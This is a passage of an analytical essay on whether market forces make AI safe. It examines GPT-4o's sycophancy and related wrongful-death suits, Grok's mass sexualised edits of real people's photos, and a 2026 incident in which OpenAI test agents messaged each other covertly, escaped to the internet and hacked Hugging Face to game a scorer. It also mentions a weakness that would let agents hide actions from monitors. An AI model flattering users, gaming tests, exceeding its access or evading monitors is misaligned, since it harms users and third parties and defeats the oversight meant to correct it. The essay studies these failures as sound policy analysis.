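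OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

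### Ratings now, harm later

People press the thumbs-up button seconds after reading an answer. If the answer encouraged someone to send their sister an angry letter, the harm comes weeks later, and they will probably blame the sister. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Diners can tell at once whether the soup is too salty, but they will never know whether the cook's cheap oil contributed to a heart attack twenty years later. Personal advice is especially hard to judge because people never find out how different advice would have turned out.

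A user could test a chatbot by describing a quarrel a second time, from the other person's side, and seeing whether its verdict changes, but few people in the middle of a quarrel will want to.

Suppose that, of every 1,000 users, flattery keeps 30 who would otherwise have left and gives 100 advice they would resent if they understood what it had done. If one in ten of those 100 find out and leave, the company is still 20 customers ahead. It loses customers overall only if more than three in ten do so. Below that rate, *a* in the first section's formula, the share of harm to buyers that the firm bears, would be negative, because removing the harm would lose the company customers.

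In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with harm that users discover late, such as a foolish business plan that fails, but not with harm they never discover. For example, someone who has lost a friend over bad advice but still thinks the advice was good will remain satisfied with the chatbot for years.

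### What people prefer and what it does to them

The best evidence on this comes from the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026), they measured both what people like in a chatbot's answers and how those answers affect people's judgement.

The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and used an AI model to judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Of the prompts, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where members had described a quarrel and asked whether they were to blame. The forum had voted that these members were to blame, but the models took their side 51 per cent of the time. Another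 set of prompts described harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared a sycophantic adviser with one that disapproved of the user's behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. In the third, participants chatted with an AI model for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own. The sycophantic model in that experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

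| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they also trusted the sycophantic model more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions. They often called it "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those with the disapproving model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those with the sycophantic one.

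People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A buyer can therefore distrust a product in general without noticing how it is affecting them.

These experiments have limits. They included no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the participants who came away surer of themselves may have been right. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because forum users had already judged who was at fault, but participants had nothing real at stake. Saying after one session that they would return is also much weaker evidence of demand than renewing a subscription. The experiments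 measured roughly the same thing as a thumbs-up, and participants preferred the adviser that left them with worse judgement.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. Their evidence supports the conclusion about markets better than it supports the testing requirement, which they did not evaluate.

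### Why OpenAI reversed course so quickly

Someone who believes markets supply safety can reply that OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the first users received it, without a regulator's order. Few regulators work that fast. A testing law written in 2024 would probably not have mentioned flattery, since OpenAI knew the model far better than lawmakers did and had no launch test for it. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users like the model.

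The reply is a good one, but lost sales do not seem to have caused the reversal. OpenAI monitored usage over the weekend but did not mention a fall in either of its accounts of the episode. It did face public criticism. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints from users, former executives and AI experts that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called it "a big story" and said several journalists had already contacted him about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour plainly broke the company's own rules, which include a section against sycophancy.

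Public criticism partly solves the credence-good problem. A person reading one flattering answer may think they have had a good idea, but someone who sees twenty strangers' screenshots notices that everyone gets the same praise. But the critics had several advantages in this case. The change was sudden, so people could compare the model with last week's version, and the flattery was exaggerated enough to be absurd. OpenAI had published a standard that critics could hold it to, and it could restore the old model in a day. If the same change had happened gradually over a year, far fewer people would have noticed. The other developers whose models Cheng and colleagues tested had also sold sycophantic models, without any comparable outcry.

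There is some evidence that OpenAI's later models were less sycophantic. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company reported that sycophantic answers on its targeted tests had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. But OpenAI chose the prompts and marked the answers, and a model can stop agreeing with false claims while still taking the user's side in every quarrel. Cheng and colleagues developed prompts and measures for this second kind of sycophancy, which others could use to check each new release.

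### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to restore the old model for paying subscribers. It soon made GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy as a result.

Some of the protesters preferred GPT-4o's writing, and others disliked losing without notice a tool they relied on, so the protests do not prove that people wanted flattery. But public pressure had moved OpenAI twice in four months, first away from a flattering model and then back towards one that its admirers found more affectionate. A company that listens to its customers will respond to both kinds of pressure, regardless of which is better for them.

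OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. By then, families were suing over what the model had said to people who later died.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and came to confide in it. He died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their lawyer said the chatbot "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said", quoted in PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. It said Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for self-harm.

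Seven more parties sued that November. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

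One case concerns a woman whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, and OpenAI has failed to halt a parallel suit that the son's estate joined, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If the allegations are true, flattery can also harm people who never used ChatGPT.

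By June there were at least 18 related suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. One of the newest came from the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. She alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. Earlier plaintiffs had alleged that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 so that it could launch a day before Google presented its own model.

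Adam Raine died about two weeks before the April update, and Alice Carrier died in July 2025, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. Both families' complaints therefore mainly concern GPT-4o's normal behaviour. Quickly withdrawing the update removed a fault that millions of people could see and mock, but it could do much less about what the model said privately to someone in despair.

These cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have taken their own lives whatever software they used, and lawyers choose the most disturbing transcripts. Courts will have to decide each family's claim on its own facts.

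State governments are now suing OpenAI too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states sued on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They present sycophancy as a way of building dependence on ChatGPT, and also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. Four more private suits followed the same day, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon.

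Another suit that autumn concerns Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died the day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Her parents allege that it had coached her to stop taking her medication and to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model. According to IBTimes UK, the family's lawyers argue that the Model Spec does not let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, one would expect this pattern if companies set their strictest limits where the injured party can easily detect the harm, as a publisher can when it finds its own text in an answer. A patient who trusts bad advice may not know that anything is wrong.

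According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still trying to find out on 1 December whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. A judgment for the families would make OpenAI pay for harm that its users' ratings did not reflect.

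## Grok's sexualised images: harm to people who are not customers

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. A user only had to supply a photo and a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the result in public. The edits harmed people who had not asked Grok for anything, whereas most of the people harmed by GPT-4o's flattery were its own users, and OpenAI could expect some of them to complain or leave.

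Such requests first surfaced in May 2025, so xAI had months of warning. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the surge began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. On 2 January, as complaints spread, he posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. xAI answered journalists' questions with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies".

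### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Extrapolated to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

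With a sample this large, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 sampled images, so chance could shift it by a fifth. Classification errors could matter more. The 3 million may also include some willing or invented people, because an image does not show whether the person in it is real or agreed to it.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days. The two image totals are close, so most of the gap comes from what each group counted. The CCDH included men and children, and the newspaper chose a conservative method. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that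 Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images from an overlapping period, 25 December to 1 January.

Outsiders could make these counts only because Grok replied in public. The counts leave out Grok's separate website and app, where WIRED found much more graphic material. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes intimate imagery made without consent as a well-documented misuse of AI, but cautions that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe such harms are.

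### Harm that the customer orders

In September Zuckerberg argued that people will not want agents that ignore what they ask. Grok met that standard when it made sexualised images at users' request. The users got the pictures and X got the activity, but the women in the photographs were harmed. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, which is a standard kind of market failure.

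This harm is harder for the market to fix than ordinary pollution. A restaurant with a better chimney can serve the same dinner without the smoke, but Grok's users had asked for the harmful images themselves. In the first section's formula, a refusal lowers T, the harm to third parties, but barely lowers B, the harm to buyers. It also raises c, the cost of safety, because the user gets nothing. Zuckerberg's balance of power doesn't help either, because a woman who also has Grok cannot use it to undo a picture that thousands of strangers have seen.

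Many of the women harmed were X's own customers and could leave. But leaving would not have removed the pictures, and the users who made them had no reason to leave.

It is less clear how much xAI gained. Users made millions of requests in a few days, but many may have come from people who joined a craze and then lost interest, and the total does not show how many people downloaded the app or subscribed because of it. When X first restricted the feature, it tried to turn the demand into revenue by having Grok's replies invite users to "subscribe to unlock these features". French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* article cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), but no court has ruled on that suspicion.

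### Three partial restrictions

| Date (2026) | What the company restricted | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January (reports differ) | Grok's account on X made images only for paying subscribers | Anyone could use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own app and website |
| 14 January | xAI said X users could no longer put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users and users of the separate app could still do so |
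| By 19 March | Grok's image tool, Imagine, became available only to paying subscribers in the app and on the website | Subscribers kept access |

The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) confirms that non-subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in photographs after the first restriction. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. By comparison, OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering ChatGPT update from all users within days.

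Public criticism was loud from the first days of January, but X restricted nothing for about a week. By then Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had contacted X and given it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. That day the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he wanted all options on the table, including a ban on X. Before the second restriction, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general announced another investigation on the day of that restriction. The timing suggests that X acted because of pressure from governments, although they might have moved more slowly without the public anger.

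The Philippine case is better evidence than timing. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, after xAI agreed to remove specific tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards. In both countries, the company changed its product to regain customers it had lost to a government block.

Japan's AI law contains no penalties. Officials summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and gave it written questions, but a week later X had not replied. By contrast, X had answered Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, within four days.

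Private pressure seems to have mattered less. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over altered pictures of her, including one from her childhood, but the second restriction had come the day before. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued on 16 March, three days before the third restriction, though the timing may be a coincidence. A campaign called Get Grok Gone delivered letters to Apple and Google on 15 January asking them to remove the app from their stores, and three US senators made a similar request. Either company could have stopped new downloads to its phones, but neither appears to have done so. No advertiser boycott seems to have prompted any of the three restrictions.

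### The investigations so far

In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. The larger cases are still open. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before changing its service, took steps to prevent such content and removed it quickly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it.

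In October Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. The investigation has already led X to block pornography for users who have not verified their age, after Ofcom found that they could see it.

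The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is asking whether X should have sent it a risk assessment of Grok before adding the chatbot's features to the platform. In December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome. French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in April.

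Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that X filed. None mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The reports complicate the case for mandates. The law already required X to assess risk, but X decided for itself which services to assess, and nobody corrected it in time.

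### The firms that refused

Other companies had restricted such images before any law specifically required it. In January 2024, after sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X and the forum 4chan, Microsoft changed its image generator, Designer, to prevent similar images. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* notes that many providers already had internal rules against such content. A complaint against xAI accuses it of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", which presupposes that a standard existed.

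The market-supply argument describes most of the industry fairly well. A company like Microsoft, which sells software to offices and schools, has far more to lose from a scandal than it could earn from these pictures. In the formula, k is the share of harm to others that a company bears, and Microsoft's reputation puts its k well above zero. But k differs between firms. Vergnolle argues that xAI left out guardrails for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and its owner has joked about the scandal, so he is unlikely to be worried about his reputation.

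A single firm that fulfils these requests matters more than a single firm with an ordinary fault, because users refused elsewhere can turn to it. If nine of ten equal firms stop losing their customers' files, nine tenths of the customers are safe. But suppose each of the ten receives 100 requests a day to undress someone in a photo, and nine refuse. If 60 per cent of the refused users go to the tenth firm, it fulfils 640 of the 1,000 requests, so the harm falls by only 36 per cent.

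The true share who would switch may be much lower. Websites that specialise in undressing people in photos existed long before Grok produced sexualised images on a large scale. But an analysis reported by Bloomberg found that Grok made 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours in early January, 84 times as many as the five leading deepfake websites combined. Grok's total includes pictures that were merely suggestive. Even so, most of these users had apparently not visited a specialist site, and acted only when a free tool was already in front of them. Refusals by mainstream companies therefore prevent a great deal of harm, and even one company can do serious damage if it stops refusing.

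### Would it be enough to punish users?

An optimist can reply that the wrongdoers were the users, and that laws on intimate images already apply to them. X took this position, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Enforcing the law against users has the advantage of leaving harmless uses alone, and it also covers people who run freely available image models on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests.

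In January, however, the laws had gaps. The UK had passed a law against creating intimate images with AI, but only on 12 January did the government announce that it would bring the offence into force that week. Images of people in bikinis could also fall outside laws that covered only nudity, and in Canada a parliamentary committee was still amending a bill that spring to cover "nearly nude" images.

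The larger difficulty is the number of cases. Irish police had opened 244 investigations into Grok images by 3 March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, Grok made an average of 190 sexualised images a minute, or 244 in less than 80 seconds. Ireland is a small country and Grok's output was worldwide, but even a thousand times as many investigations, at one image each, would have covered less than a tenth of the total. Prosecutors also have to identify each user, who may live abroad, and they start after the image has spread. xAI could refuse all the requests at once, before anyone saw the result.

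### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools built to make such material, general services without sufficient protections against it, and people who deliberately use AI to make it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that instead of reprimanding platforms, "we should tackle the technology behind it". Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

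The ban should change little for a company that already refuses these requests effectively, except that it will have to prove it does. It should mainly affect firms that are not restrained by concern for their reputation, because it penalises them for harm that their customers will not punish. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects it at least to make large companies think harder about protective measures.

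The ban will be harder to enforce against specialist sites. On its first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research by a German think tank reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Commission used its older powers that day to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing the first. Her doubt is fair about X, but the Digital Services Act regulates platforms, and a small website that sells undressed pictures directly to its visitors may never be large enough to have to file a risk report.

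## The Hugging Face breach: harm before any sale

Grok was on the market when it produced its sexualised images, so users could at least have left in protest. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own systems broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never intended to sell the model behind most of the attack.

### What happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep apart during training began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service in May, and some agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of this late that month. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, but the managers in charge did not know about the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning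 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warnings.

The tests scored agents on finding and using security flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The break-in did not raise their scores, because the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

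Two outside organisations examined the agents' records: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later and announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California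 Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 29 July). The damage was small for an intruder with that much access, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen to limit it.

Hugging Face was not the only victim. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

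Anthropic and Google also reported unauthorised access during security tests after OpenAI disclosed its own, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Anthropic said on 30 July that three of its models breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

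### What a customer could have done

An internal test has no buyers, so B is zero in the first section's formula, and how closely customers watch the firm no longer matters. The firm weighs the cost of safety only against the share of the harm to others that it expects to bear. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI over these tests and no chance to refuse them.

Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 5 per cent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released as a product. Its customers might have objected had they known, but they could not see OpenAI's test systems, and the product they used behaved differently. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had built this protection for its customers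 but had not applied it in the earlier tests.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, because a test can't measure what a model can do if a safeguard makes the model refuse. But this doesn't explain why nobody was watching, since monitoring would not have interfered with the test. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says that its August version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had by then studied the breach and improved its monitors, so the July version might have done worse. Even a poor monitor would have cost little compared with the harm that followed.

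OpenAI also had reasons apart from its customers to contain the agents. The agents later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a developer that loses control of its computers could lose its most valuable secrets. Such self-interest is a real safeguard, and the market-supply argument could reasonably count it, but it worked unevenly here. When an internal team saw agents misbehaving in May, the warning did not reach the people who needed it. When agents crashed a service that OpenAI's researchers depended on, the company opened a security incident the next day, fixed the service and carried on.

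The case is also awkward for supporters of mandates. OpenAI runs these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a law that made developers test their models would have required more of the activity that caused the harm. A useful rule would have to cover how developers contain and monitor their tests. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company is writing the framework itself.

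In November, Sam Altman called the breach a complete mistake but argued that developers can make AI safe only by exposing it to real use, since some risks appear only there (Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026)). This fairly describes how OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's flattery, but learning from real use does not help with agents that reach the outside world before anyone has decided to release them.

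### The pauses

The best evidence for the market-supply argument is that between August and October, OpenAI and Anthropic followed Jensen Huang's advice to stop when in doubt, even though no court or regulator had ordered them to.

| Step | Length | Known cost | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced 18 August) | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | "Significant cost and delays", with no figure | The Hugging Face breach |
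| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments (announced 31 August) | Several weeks for the training environments | No figure | Its own breaches |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | No figure | Another agent reached the internet on 20 September |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | No new date given | The planned October release | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

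Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of OpenAI's second pause, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives the reason for shelving the model.

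These steps were expensive, though nobody has published what they cost, and a company that cared only about appearances could have done much less. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about 40 per cent of the two-month lead that Zuckerberg called "incredibly valuable", although they covered different work and a day's pause does not always cause a day's delay. Altman also said in November that he had moved a quarter of the product engineers to safety work.

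Customers do not seem to have asked for any of it. Altman recalled that he grasped the scale of the breach when a member of his security team wrote that he had never seen anything like it. Hugging Face's public demands, the press and outside researchers added pressure. A Senate investigation opened on 9 September, before the second pause, and the lawsuits came later. Fear of future rules may have played a part, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but the order of events suggests that alarm inside the companies mattered more than pressure from officials.

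The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the market-supply argument better than the training pauses do. An agent that exceeds its permissions endangers the business that gives it access to files, so OpenAI had the same commercial reason to wait as Meta had with Muse. Soon afterwards, on 2 December, OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, would be available through Amazon's cloud service.

Outsiders could verify very little. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and had unusually good access, seeing more than a thousand unredacted records. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their review did not cover its planned repairs. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In October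 METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI replied that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

The September incident gives some indication of how well the first repairs worked. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered an alert of the highest severity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. California's attorney general alleges that on 20 September the company's monitors caught the escaping agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested this allegation, and OpenAI may not have given the alert its highest severity rating. During the pause that followed, OpenAI set teams of agents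 to attack its defences, and they found new ways out to the internet. The company deserves credit for looking for these holes and publishing what it found, but they were still open when it restarted training in August.

### Did the market punish anyone?

No major customer appears to have left OpenAI or renegotiated its contract over the breach, though sales should have suffered if buyers disliked what had happened. In December OpenAI was expanding its sales of security tools through Amazon and cited the example of JPMorgan Chase, which uses OpenAI's models to test its own defences (*OpenAI анонсировала GPT-6.2 Cyber и выделяет $25 млн на киберзащиту* (2026)). OpenAI chose that example, so it doesn't show whether other customers stayed away.

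The revenue figures point the same way but are less certain. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from the more than $40 billion reported by The Business Times in mid-August. The newer figure rests on unnamed sources, and the two reports may not have measured the same thing. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64 per cent above its March valuation of $852 billion. Investors may not agree to that valuation, but OpenAI would probably not ask for so much if it expected them to punish it. Anthropic's number of million-dollar customers also grew between April and September, a period that includes its own disclosures.

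Customers had little reason to switch from OpenAI. It said the breach had not affected their data or the products they use, and the obvious alternatives had reported accidents of their own. The breach may even have impressed some customers, since banks pay OpenAI for models that are good at finding security flaws in computer systems.

The market did produce some useful defences. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, which supports Zuckerberg's claim that widely shared AI lets defenders keep up. It has since turned the experience into Nightwatch, a service that watches for suspicious activity in a company's account, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*. Nightwatch, which is available only to paying business customers, reduces the harm to third parties, but the possible victims pay for it rather than the developers whose agents escape. The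 breach also did not deter Huang's company, Nvidia, which announced in September that it would acquire Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal had not closed by December.

### Compensation and the courts

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the complete records of its agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Delangue chose not to sue. Liability cannot deter a firm if its victims do not sue.

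Others have sued instead. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported the first case, brought by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. The group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", the same complaint economists make. The agents did not break into the group's own computers, but the group says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the breach to regulators and the public. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*.

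A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports the coalition's complaint that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI says the main model was for internal use only. The mistake is easy to make because product rules usually start to apply at release, and here the harm came earlier.

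California brought the largest case. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. If so, a customer who read every public disclosure would have known about roughly a third of the incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

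Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. He has named two defendants, so if each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000. If OpenAI's revenue is $70 billion a year, which is uncertain, it takes in that much in about three minutes. If a court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered as a separate violation, the penalty would be $88 million, or about eleven hours of revenue.

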